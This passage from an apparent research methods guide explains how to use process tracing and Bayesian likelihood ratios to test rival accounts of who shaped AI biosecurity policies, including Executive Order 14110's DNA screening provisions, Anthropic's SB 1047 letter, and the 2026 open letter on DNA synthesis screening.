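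Former staff are not neutral either. One told the newspaper that the White House had "kneecapped themselves" in their ability to make lasting policy. Someone who thinks that may be quick to believe that a company wrote the new text because no experts were left to write it. That hypothesis is reasonable, since a small team has less time to draft and needs more outside help, but someone who had already left could only guess. Three of the four former officials who described the cuts had served under both presidents. Such officials are especially useful because they can compare how the two administrations dealt with outsiders.

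A smaller team also makes anonymity harder to protect. The description "a White House biosecurity official" could have fit about 30 people in 2024, but in 2026 it might identify one person to every colleague. Mosley mentions that researchers sometimes delay publication to protect the people they interview. A researcher could interview the drafters of NSTM-6 now, while they still remember why they chose 50 nucleotides, and agree to publish nothing until the drafters have left the government.

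## Process tracing: testing rival accounts of who shaped a provision

A matching phrase, a released email or an interview rarely explains a provision by itself, because each covers only part of how officials wrote it. Process tracing combines such evidence to test rival accounts of a single case, step by step. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method partly through a Sherlock Holmes story.

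### From a provision to a list of evidence

Suppose a new federal policy requires DNA suppliers to report every refused order within 48 hours, and a biosecurity group had written to officials asking for exactly that.

The researcher first specifies the provision and its date. "Who shaped the screening policy?" is too broad to test, but the researcher can investigate why the deadline is 48 hours. Collier recommends taking good snapshots of a situation at several moments before explaining how it changed. Here the snapshots would be the dated wording on refused orders in every known draft.

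The next step is to list the rival accounts. One should nearly always be that officials acted on their own plans. The others should be just as specific, because the strength of a piece of evidence depends on which accounts are being compared. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) illustrates this with a murder. If the police find suspect A's glove at the scene, it looks bad for A when the only other suspect is a stranger. It looks much less bad when the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted the glove. Similarly, finding the 48-hour phrase in both the letter and the policy is fairly good evidence against the account that an official made up the deadline, but almost no evidence against the account that the group and the officials both took it from an old industry protocol. A researcher who asked only whether the group had influence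 would miss this difference.

Each account implies a chain of events, and most of them should have left some evidence:

| Step | If officials took the deadline from the group | If officials had already planned it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The group and the drafters were in touch before the deadline appeared in a draft | Contact may have come later or not at all |
| Proposal | A dated letter, slide or meeting note in which the group asks for 48 hours | An older government document with the same deadline |
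| Receipt | An email or calendar entry that puts the request in a drafter's hands | A plan that circulated among drafters before the letter arrived |
| Drafting | The deadline first appears after the drafters received the request | The deadline appears before the letter, or after an internal meeting |
| Survival in review | Drafters cite the group's arguments when other departments object | Drafters cite their own earlier plan |

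Text comparison helps most with the proposal and the drafts. Freedom-of-information requests can show that officials received the proposal, and interviews can cover phone calls and the arguments made during review. Review is easy to overlook, but one group may write the letter that saves a provision another group proposed.

The researcher searches last, after writing the list. This order makes it harder to treat whatever turns up as confirmation and helps the researcher interpret gaps. Missing emails count against the group's account only if the search would probably have found them had they existed. When the president's own staff wrote the text and their papers are still closed, a lack of emails is very weak evidence against that account.

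### Four tests

Collier sorts evidence into four tests, building on categories from the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether an account must pass them to survive, and in whether passing is enough to confirm it. For the account that officials took the deadline from the group's letter, they might look like this:

| Test | Example | If the researcher finds it | If the evidence points the other way |
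|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The group met the drafters in the month they chose the deadline | Slightly strengthens the account | Slightly weakens it |
| Hoop | The letter arrived before the first draft with the deadline | Keeps the account in contention | Eliminates it |
| Smoking gun | A drafter wrote to a colleague, "I've put in the 48 hours from their letter" | Confirms it | Weakens it somewhat |
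| Doubly decisive | Drafters kept a complete log of where every change came from, and the entry for the deadline names the letter | Confirms it and eliminates the rivals | Eliminates it |

A failed hoop test eliminates only the account the researcher wrote down. If the letter arrived too late, it was not the source, but someone from the group may have phoned a month earlier, which would be a new account with its own chain of events. Doubly decisive evidence is rare because few offices keep a log like the one in the table.

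Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the weight of evidence depends on what the researcher already knows and how they word the hypothesis. For example, a stakeholder's meeting with the drafters is a straw in the wind if the drafters met every interested group that month, but it is stronger evidence if they met only that group.

Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories. In their view, evidence favours one account over another by some amount, and classifying it adds nothing. They mention an earlier illustration of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a 20% chance of turning up if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. Such evidence would be helpful but far from conclusive, because it is only four times as likely under one account as under the other.

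### Calculating with likelihood ratios

That "four times" is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one account is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, uses the ratio to update the odds between two accounts, A and B, after finding evidence E:

P(A | E) ÷ P(B | E) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(E | A) ÷ P(E | B)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if account A is true. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

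Let A be the account that the deadline came from the group's letter, and B the account that officials had planned it themselves. Suppose the researcher starts by thinking B four times as likely, then finds three pieces of evidence. The 48-hour phrase appears in both texts. In a released email, an official tells colleagues that the deadline came from the letter. A second official tells the researcher the same thing in an interview. With invented probabilities, the calculation goes as follows:

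| Evidence | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Matching phrase | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Email | 40% | 5% | 8 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Interview | 50% | 10% | 5 | 30 to 1 | 97% |

The starting odds have to leave out any evidence that will be used to update them. A researcher may have chosen this provision because the phrase matched, and may already have raised their estimate for that reason. Fairfield and Charman point out in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* that known facts belong in the starting estimate, and that coming across them again should not change it. Including the match in the starting odds and then multiplying by 3 would count it twice.

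For interviews, Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as the fact that the person made the statement, without assuming that the statement is true. The 10% in the table is therefore the chance that the official would tell this story even if the group's letter had nothing to do with the deadline, perhaps because they misremember or want to seem open to advice.

#### When two sources are really one

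The last row of the table assumes that the interview adds something to the email. Suppose instead that the second official never saw the letter and knows the story only from the first official's email. Once the researcher has the email, the interview is about equally likely under both accounts, so its ratio falls from 5 to 1:

(1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 8 × 1 = 6

The odds stay at 6 to 1, and the probability is 86% instead of 97%.

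The email would have the same weakness if the first official was only repeating what the group's lobbyist had said at a reception, because a lobbyist might claim credit under either account. The email's ratio might then drop from 8 to 2, which would make the odds (1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 2 × 1 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. An article that listed the matching phrase, the email and the interview would still look convincing.

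Fairfield and Charman dealt with shared sources in a study of Chilean politics. In 2005, the right-wing opposition agreed to end a tax break for the rich. Fairfield argued that it did so because the president had challenged it to during an election campaign in which inequality was a major issue. A finance ministry official and the former president both said this in interviews. The two had presumably discussed it, so Fairfield and Charman counted their statements as one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 10.

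Another piece of evidence from the same study favored Fairfield's explanation much more strongly over one rival than over another. Informants said the government had considered ending the tax break several times before, but gave up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence 1,000 times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under the rival that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, since the same institutions had failed to produce agreement earlier. They judged it only about twice as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under the rival that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less at stake by 2005.

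### Whether the numbers add rigour

Fairfield and Charman suggest expressing likelihood ratios in decibels, the scale used for loudness, so that each factor of ten adds 10 decibels. They would call 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, decisive. The three ratios in the invented example multiply to 120, or about 21 decibels, before any allowance for shared sources. By that standard, the 97% probability rests on good but not decisive evidence.

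They also acknowledge that no clear procedure exists for turning interviews and emails into probabilities, and they warn that using numbers may hide this problem behind "false precision". One- or two-day workshops did not teach people to use the method successfully. Their appendix applying the method to six observations about the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

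Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, is much more critical and concludes that the method in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for" in several respects. One claim Zaks examines is that the method prevents confirmation bias, which the invented example gives some reason to doubt. The researcher set the chance of the email under account B at 5% by judgement alone. Someone who thought that officials often credit outsiders out of politeness might choose 20%, which would cut the email's ratio from 8 to 2. A researcher who wanted to credit the group could choose favourable numbers throughout and still do the arithmetic correctly.

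Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism*, taking a far more positive view of what the method can do. They also tried to clarify the requirement that competing hypotheses be mutually exclusive. This requirement is awkward for studies of influence, since officials may have planned a deadline and then taken the figure of 48 hours from a letter. Fairfield and Charman had earlier proposed adding mixed hypotheses, such as "mostly the plan" and "mostly the letter", though they acknowledged that words like "mostly" are hard to define. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommended Zaks's earlier work on rival explanations that do not exclude each other.

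The evidence on AI biosecurity provisions is usually too thin for a final probability to mean much, but the ratios can still be worth writing down. If two researchers disagree about the 48-hour deadline, comparing their ratios will show whether one of them trusts the interviewee more or thinks the phrase is more common. Fairfield and Charman consider this one of the method's most valuable uses. They also suggest that authors can report only the ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds, which would suit a subject where people begin with strong opinions about the power of AI companies.

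### Who shaped the biological section of Executive Order 14110

The 2023 order is hard to trace because it had no public draft. Section 4 also contains both the reporting requirements for developers of powerful AI models and the biological section, 4.4, which includes the screening framework. These provisions are easy to confuse, but evidence that someone wrote the reporting requirements is not evidence that they wrote the biological section.

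The most useful provision to trace in the biological section is the one that made screening a condition of federal research money, because earlier federal guidance had been voluntary. It dates from 30 October 2023. At least four accounts are worth testing: that RAND drafted it, that AI companies prompted it, that biosecurity specialists prompted it, and that officials acted on their own plans.

#### RAND's drafts

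Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a large part in the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarised the story and linked RAND's role to the reporting requirements. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Politico had found that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before President Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

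Cruz's letter is partisan. In it, he accuses the administration of using AI rules to control speech, and he had a strong incentive to exaggerate RAND's role. But RAND's spokesperson conceded that RAND had made recommendations, which makes the basic claim credible. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a recommendation can include a drafted paragraph.

For the reporting requirements, this is good evidence that RAND was in contact with the White House and sent it proposals. It is unclear how much of RAND's wording survived. The evidence is weaker for the funding condition, because "Section 4" covers both kinds of provision and Cruz's examples are about AI standards and reporting.

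Cruz added that the order included all six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, just under six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz did not list the six, so a researcher would need to check the testimony for anything about DNA screening. Even a match would be hard to interpret, because if RAND was already helping with the order, Alstott could have been recommending things that were in the draft.

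RAND's proposals may also have started inside the government. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes Politico's observation that Matheny and Alstott worked together at OSTP and the National Security Council before joining RAND in 2022. They could have developed an idea as officials and later brought it back to the White House as think tank advice.

#### Warnings from companies and specialists

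Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the company had spent six months studying how AI could contribute to the misuse of biology. Fox News quotes him as saying that Anthropic had worked with "world-class biosecurity experts". Four days earlier, Anthropic and six other AI companies had announced voluntary commitments at the White House. The Washington Times (2023) reports that these covered testing, cybersecurity, insider threats and ways to help people recognise AI-generated content, and that Biden said the same day that executive action would follow soon.

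The testimony therefore came too late to give Biden the idea of an order, but early enough to affect what went into it. But Anthropic worried about what an AI model might tell someone who wanted to make a weapon, which is a reason to make developers test their models and report the results. None of the commitments the newspaper listed concerned who may buy DNA. So the warnings are better evidence that companies influenced the reporting requirements than that they influenced the funding condition, although they may have helped persuade officials that an order on AI should deal with biology at all.

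Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes in a black box onto the White House grounds as a warning. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The briefing would have given officials who attended a vivid reason to control the sale of such ingredients. To test whether it led to the funding condition, a researcher should first establish its date, perhaps from the visitor logs that the Biden White House published. If the briefing took place after 30 October 2023, this explanation fails the hoop test. If it took place earlier, the researcher should then check whether a draft written before the briefing already contained the condition.

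Casagrande's warning was not independent of Anthropic's. Casagrande (2023) wrote in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, prepared for a Senate forum in December 2023, that Anthropic had approached Gryphon to test its models for biological risks. Gryphon had worked with AI developers since February 2023 and had also collaborated with RAND on an experiment that compared attack plans by teams with and without a chatbot. Officials who heard from Anthropic, Gryphon and RAND may have thought they had three independent sources when all three were partly describing shared work. If a former official told an interviewer that "the tests convinced us", the remark would fit the company account, the specialist account and the RAND account about equally well.

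#### Plans the government already had

There is older evidence of the officials' own plans in the health department's 2010 guidance and, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes, a federal advisory board's calls for mandatory screening. Biden had also signed an order on biotechnology on 12 September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT came out. Sherwood-Randall cited that order when describing the administration's approach to biotechnology in a speech about bioterrorism (*Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security*, 2024).

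The account in which officials acted on existing plans passes its hoop test, because the government was working on screening long before AI companies warned of the risk. But the guidance was voluntary, and someone decided to make federal funding conditional on screening. That person could have been an official, someone at RAND, or a specialist who had argued for this for years. Officials and specialists are hard to separate here, because the board that wanted mandatory screening advised the government but drew on outside experts.

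According to AlterNet, Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser on AI, said the Biden administration was "very alert" to biological risk and pointed to the order's long section on biology. He would probably say this whoever had drafted the section. He also now advises Anthropic, which has its own interest in being associated with early warnings about biology. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any pair of accounts, so it does little to distinguish between them.

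| Evidence | AI reporting requirements | Funding condition for DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's drafts and recommendations | Good evidence that RAND contributed | Possible contribution, but no link to this provision |
| Companies' testimony and commitments of July 2023 | Fits the subject and the timing | Helps explain the interest in biology, but not the condition |
| Casagrande's briefing | Fits the subject, if early enough | Fits the subject, if early enough |
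| Screening guidance and the advisory board's calls | No bearing | Good evidence that the idea of screening came earlier |

#### Which accounts survive

None of the four accounts can be ruled out entirely, because they can all be true together and nobody has published a draft that would eliminate one. The evidence best supports the view that officials built on existing government work on screening, which outside specialists had influenced for years, when warnings about AI had made biology a more urgent concern. RAND's drafting is the best-documented outside contribution to Section 4 and may have included the funding condition. The published evidence on the AI companies shows contact, but no request for the condition and no draft in which a company proposed it.

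The evidence therefore does not show that Anthropic or RAND wrote the biological section, but while the president's papers remain closed, it also cannot rule out that one or both influenced it.

Cruz asked RAND for a detailed explanation of its role and, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), a list of meetings. These could help, but a RAND draft of Section 4.4 that contained the funding condition would be far more useful, especially alongside an earlier government draft without it. If the condition was already in the government's draft before RAND sent anything, RAND did not introduce it. A researcher could file a FOIA request with OSTP for whatever RAND sent.

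### Anthropic's letter on California's SB 1047

The record is much more complete for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt plans for preventing catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter with a detailed list of changes, and promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them. The committee passed an amended version about three weeks later.

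In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as roughly halfway between the original and its own proposal:

| Anthropic's request in July | The amended bill, according to Anthropic in August | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator | Abolished, but another agency received some of its powers | Mostly |
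| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm has occurred | Much narrower, though the attorney general could still seek court orders | Partly |
| Make the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in its liability | Liability connected to the quality of the plan | Yes |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not addressed | No |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Not addressed | No |
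| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not addressed | No |

Anthropic's signed August letter to Newsom also removes most of the doubt about whether the July letter is genuine. The public copy of the July letter came from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and readers questioned its authenticity in an online discussion, *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* The August letter refers to Anthropic's "Support if Amended" letter and describes many of the same requests.

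Unlike the drafters of Executive Order 14110, the bill's author, Wiener, explained the changes in public. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes his statement to TechCrunch: "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed." Wiener believed the changes had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry".

This comes close to a smoking gun, but Wiener had a reason to mention Anthropic whatever had prompted the amendments, because a final vote was coming and support from a leading AI company would have been useful. Others had also asked for changes. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* reproduces a post of 16 August in which Wiener credited feedback from AI developers, startups and academics. Maginative also reports that many critics doubted the planned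 regulator would have enough expertise, so Anthropic was not alone in objecting to it.

Some of the pressure probably came too late to shape the amendments. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) sent Newsom their objections on 15 August, just before the state committee passed the bill, and Wiener was describing the amendments in public the next day. The Democrats may have raised the same points earlier, but their letter is unlikely to have caused the changes.

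The evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments as a package is strong. The company sent specific requests to the right committee before the change, several of them appeared in the new version, and the bill's author named the company when explaining why. Anthropic's account is also more believable because it includes the requests that failed. Whether the company was responsible for any single amendment is less certain. The best amendment to investigate would be one that few others had requested, perhaps the link between a safety plan's quality and liability. A researcher could compare the other letters sent to the committee with the successive versions of the bill, which California publishes.

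Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The following year the legislature passed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans. Anthropic had recommended publication in its July 2024 letter, but *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, attributes the bill to the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened. To connect the letter with SB 53, a researcher would have to trace the idea through that group, starting with what its members had read and whom they had met.

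## Mixed affiliations, joint letters, omitted provisions and unexplained numbers

A researcher can trace a request from a letter to a provision and still be unable to say which group succeeded, because the sender may belong to more than one. Richard Ebright is a chemistry professor at Rutgers University, runs the company APY Therapeutics, and co-founded Biosafety Now, which campaigns on risky research. If Ebright persuaded officials to change a provision, academics, companies and biosecurity specialists could each claim the success.

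### People who belong to more than one group

The Foundation for American Innovation's open letter on DNA screening, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), gives Ebright's three roles in its list of signatories. Boaz Barak signed as both a member of OpenAI's technical staff and a Harvard professor, and Robert Sebra as both a Mount Sinai professor and the head of Panacent Biosciences.

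Such lists can also leave out the affiliation most relevant to the policy being studied. Bryce Nickels signed as a Rutgers professor and co-founder of Biosafety Now, but the entry omits the NIH contract under which Nickels reviewed drafts of the gain-of-function policy.

The choice of category can decide which group seems to have won. Suppose a study attributes ten provisions to outsiders, and one professor with Ebright's three kinds of role was behind two of them:

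| How the study classifies the professor | Companies | Academics | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Company founder | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Biosecurity specialist | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Each group ranks first under one of the classifications, even though the provisions stay the same. Splitting the professor's two provisions equally among the three roles would leave companies and specialists tied, which is no more informative.

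It is better to find out in which role the professor made each request. Useful evidence includes the letterhead, who paid for the professor's time and whose staff worked on the letter. A request that suits one role but conflicts with another is especially useful. For example, a professor whose company sells screening software, but who asks the government to accept free alternatives, is probably not acting for the company. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the study should report the totals under every reasonable classification.

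Affiliations also change. Ben Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports at the White House while on a Georgetown salary, and now advises Anthropic. A researcher who used Buchanan's current job would credit Anthropic with the limits, and one who used the salary would credit CSET, Georgetown's think tank. Buchanan says they answered only to the president and senior staff, which would mean crediting the government. That is the best starting assumption because it fits the job Buchanan held at the time. Emails in which CSET or Anthropic told Buchanan what to propose would be a reason to change it.

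Shared funding raises a similar problem. If a researcher treated everyone with a common funder as one actor, any success by CSET would be partly credited to Anthropic, because an early investor in Anthropic also backed CSET's main funder. A grant agreement that specified a policy position, or a draft the two organisations had exchanged, would be much better evidence that they acted together.

Biosecurity firms that work for AI developers are hard to classify too. Gryphon, which Anthropic approached to test its models, also worked with RAND. In the appendix on biological misuse in AI 800-1, NIST cites think tanks in five notes and AI companies in four. Recoding one RAND note as industry work because of RAND's connection with Gryphon would reverse that lead. The recoding would be hard to defend, since testing Anthropic's models does not make all of Gryphon's research Anthropic's, let alone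 RAND's. But a lead of one note is too small to support any conclusion about which group NIST relied on more.

### The 2026 open letter on DNA screening

The open letter on DNA screening creates a different difficulty because all three groups signed it. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised it in June 2026. Fortune (2026) calls the first nonpartisan and the second conservative-leaning. The more than 120 signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, the protein designer David Baker, the directors of several biosecurity organisations, and four executives of the DNA seller Twist Bioscience.

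The signatories called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it. They also wanted suppliers to verify customers and record their orders, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence that got through. They urged Congress to act that session and applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway", but did not endorse a bill by name.

The reference could be to any of several bills. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, and another that would have NIST develop technical standards. NTI wants Congress to combine two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House.

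If Congress passes such a law, the letter alone will not show which group to credit. The companies, academics and specialists signed the same requests on the same day, so the letter is equally likely to exist whichever group influenced legislators most. In process tracing terms, its likelihood ratio is 1 for any two of these three explanations.

The requests were not new either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had already urged Congress to write screening requirements into law so they would not change with each administration. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argued for mandatory screening in January, more than four months before the letter. The signatories also praised legislation already in progress, so their letter cannot have started it.

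It is also unclear how independent the signatories were. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the strategy of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit whose two co-founders both signed. Sentinel had published that strategy on the Institute for Progress's website the same month. Counting the institute and Sentinel as separate sources of pressure would probably overstate the support.

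#### When the coalition is the cause

Sometimes there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a senator will vote for mandatory screening only if DNA sellers accept the cost and scientists accept the inconvenience. The bill would fail if either group refused, so both influenced the law. This is the reverse of overdetermination, in which each group could have produced the result alone. Because both groups were necessary, it makes no sense to ask whether the sellers deserve 40% or 60% of the credit.

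Political scientists have reasons to think that mixed coalitions matter. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Dwidar describes research on whether groups have more influence over agencies when they lobby in organisationally diverse or bipartisan coalitions. The interviewer summarises the finding as diverse coalitions changing policy. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, theorised that lobbying during White House budget office review can be influential, especially when groups agree. *Policy Influence* argues that researchers should study the whole lobbying coalition instead of individual comments. For the open letter, that means asking first whether the coalition changed the law, and then which of its members did.

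Legislators may still have paid attention to only some of the signatories. Fortune opened its report with the AI executives, and a senator's aide might say that their signatures secured a meeting that 50 professors could not have. Several aides from different offices would need to say so independently, because news coverage could have given them all the same impression.

A researcher could also look for details that only some signatories wanted. The letter does not mention audits or penalties, but one signatory called for both in The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. If a bill gained an audit requirement after that person lobbied for it, that would be fairly good evidence of individual influence. However, the Cotton–Klobuchar bill provides for audits too, so the researcher would have to check whether the requirement was there first.

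Drafts of the letter could show who asked for which words. The organisers are private bodies and need not release them, but Baker and several other signatories work at the University of Washington, a state university. A public records request there might produce the organisers' invitation and an earlier draft. If the passage on record-keeping was in the final letter but not in the draft sent to scientists, the researcher would know to ask who added it.

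Five months after the letter, the White House issued NSTM-6, which requires suppliers to keep records. But it applies only to buyers with federal funding, and President Trump had ordered the revision more than a year before anyone signed the letter. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt, who signed the letter, told Science afterwards that they hoped the policy would push suppliers to screen all their customers. The letter's main request therefore remained unmet.

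### Restrictions that never appeared

NSTM-6 also leaves out restrictions that some specialists would have liked. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that its rules for benchtop synthesizers cover only new machines, although laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, which shows that officials had thought about those machines. Manufacturers may have talked officials out of a requirement, officials may have thought it too expensive, or nobody may have proposed one. A draft that required trade-ins or buybacks would show that officials had weakened the provision, and correspondence from around the date of that draft might explain why.

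A more striking omission is in the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, under which developers can let the government review advanced AI models before release. Matt (2026), in the biosecurity and AI newsletter *Five Things*, observed that the review was about cybersecurity and that biology was "conspicuously" out of scope. AI companies had an obvious interest in a narrower review. But officials had just seen new models break into computer networks, which could explain the focus on cybersecurity without any lobbying.

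The withheld draft of the order, dated 24 May, could show whether someone removed biological tests in the last nine days. If it included them, a researcher would know which emails and meetings to investigate. If it did not, biology might have been dropped earlier or never included.

#### How Yackee studied blocked rules

Political scientists call it agenda blocking when a group gets officials to abandon a proposal before it becomes policy. Abandoned proposals are usually hard to find, but Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, partly solved this by using advance notices, in which American agencies describe an idea and ask for comments before they propose a rule. These notices leave a record of the idea even if the agency later drops it.

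Yackee followed 19 transport rules that began this way, of which agencies finalised 12 and withdrew seven. The study had four steps:

1. Coders compared each advance notice with the proposed rule or withdrawal notice that followed, and recorded whether the agency had moved towards more regulation, less, or neither.
2. They read a sample of 230 comments on the advance notices and recorded which direction each commenter wanted.
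3. Researchers telephoned the commenters and asked whether they had also communicated privately with officials. They got 133 interviews.
4. Yackee tested whether commenters with private contact were more likely to have got the direction they wanted.

Almost 40% of those who answered the question had been in private contact with officials. They had an estimated 82% chance of getting the direction they wanted, compared with 58% for everyone else. The gap was 41 percentage points for the withdrawn rules and 18 points for the finalised ones, so private lobbying may be especially useful for stopping a rule. But only 41 respondents had commented on withdrawn rules, and Yackee calls this result suggestive.

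The direction of cause is also uncertain. Everyone who comments on a withdrawn rule gets the same outcome, so the gap appears because the people in private contact were more likely to want the rule withdrawn. They may have persuaded the agency, or the agency might equally have decided to drop the rule first and then talked more to people who would welcome the decision.

Of the 20 commenters in Yackee's study who had private contact on the withdrawn rules, ten represented governments and only four represented businesses, which does not fit the usual picture of companies quietly killing regulation. The other six were in a category that combined academics, think tanks, campaign groups and ordinary citizens, so Yackee's figures could not show whether protein designers had been more successful than NTI in a similar case.

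A researcher could adapt the method to AI biosecurity by treating requests for information as advance notices. NIST's October 2024 request on chemical and biological AI models, for instance, is a dated list of subjects officials were considering. If later guidance omits one of these subjects, the researcher can check who opposed it in the replies and ask those people about private contact with officials. This approach would still miss ideas that officials gave up before they wrote anything down, which only interviews are likely to recover.

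### The screening policy that came 15 months late

A delay can benefit a group as much as an omission can. Trump's May 2025 order set an August deadline for replacing the 2024 screening framework, and the White House missed it by 15 months. On ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that the page would be updated afterward.

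The delay in enforceable rules helped some DNA sellers and hurt others. NTI notes that, according to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. The delay prolonged the advantage of firms that skipped screening, which gave them a motive to slow the policy down, but so far no evidence has emerged that any of them tried.

There are several other plausible causes, and each would probably have left different records:

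| Possible cause | What the records might contain |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | Long gaps with no new draft and no objections waiting for an answer |
| Disagreement between agencies | Conflicting edits, or memos about who should do the testing |
| Objections from sellers or universities | A complaint, followed by a pause or a weaker draft |
| A more ambitious design | New drafts that add tests, reporting duties or penalties |

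The first explanation has some support, since the White House lost most of its biosecurity staff. The last does too, because agencies would have needed time to agree on the changes in NSTM-6. Suppliers attested to their own compliance under the 2024 framework, but NSTM-6 requires NIST to verify screening software and test suppliers. It also requires benchtop machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and grant recipients who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies may also have argued over money, since Drew Endy of Stanford told Science it was uncertain whether NIST would get the funds for its new duties.

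All four causes could be real, because a 15-month delay can have one cause in its first three months and another in its last six. A researcher should therefore put every known draft and meeting on a timeline and ask what officials were waiting for in each gap, rather than why the policy as a whole was late. A lobbyist's complaint in March 2026 might explain why nothing appeared in April, but it could not explain why the White House missed a deadline in August 2025.

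Lobbying may also have shortened the delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation was sending OSTP recommendations in July 2025, and the open letter made screening national news a year later. If officials had planned internally to publish in early 2027 and moved the date up after the letter, the signatories would have influenced the policy's timing, even if they did not change its text.

### The 10^23 threshold

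Some numbers are hard to trace because the policy doesn't explain them, even though they are precise and easy to search for. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, required developers to report on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations). For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, or 1,000 times lower. The order did not explain either figure.

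Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined what the lower threshold covered when it was new. One model exceeded it: xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. The model has 100 billion parameters and its developers trained it on a trillion tokens, the small units into which they divide the data. A common rule of thumb puts the computing used at six operations per parameter per token:

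6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23

This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, which is six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the computing used to train biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. A developer that kept up with this trend could go from a tenth of the threshold to the full amount in little more than a year.

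The threshold therefore excluded almost every existing model but covered many that developers were likely to build next. Officials might have looked at a list of models and chosen it for that reason. They might instead have divided 10^26 by 1,000 because biological models are smaller, or an outside group might have suggested the number. American protein designers had reason to be pleased, since the only model above the threshold was Chinese, but this is equally true under all three explanations, so it doesn't help show which is correct.

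It is unclear who proposed 10^23. RAND is an obvious candidate because it sent recommendations to the White House while officials were writing the order, but the evidence of its involvement does not show that it proposed this number.

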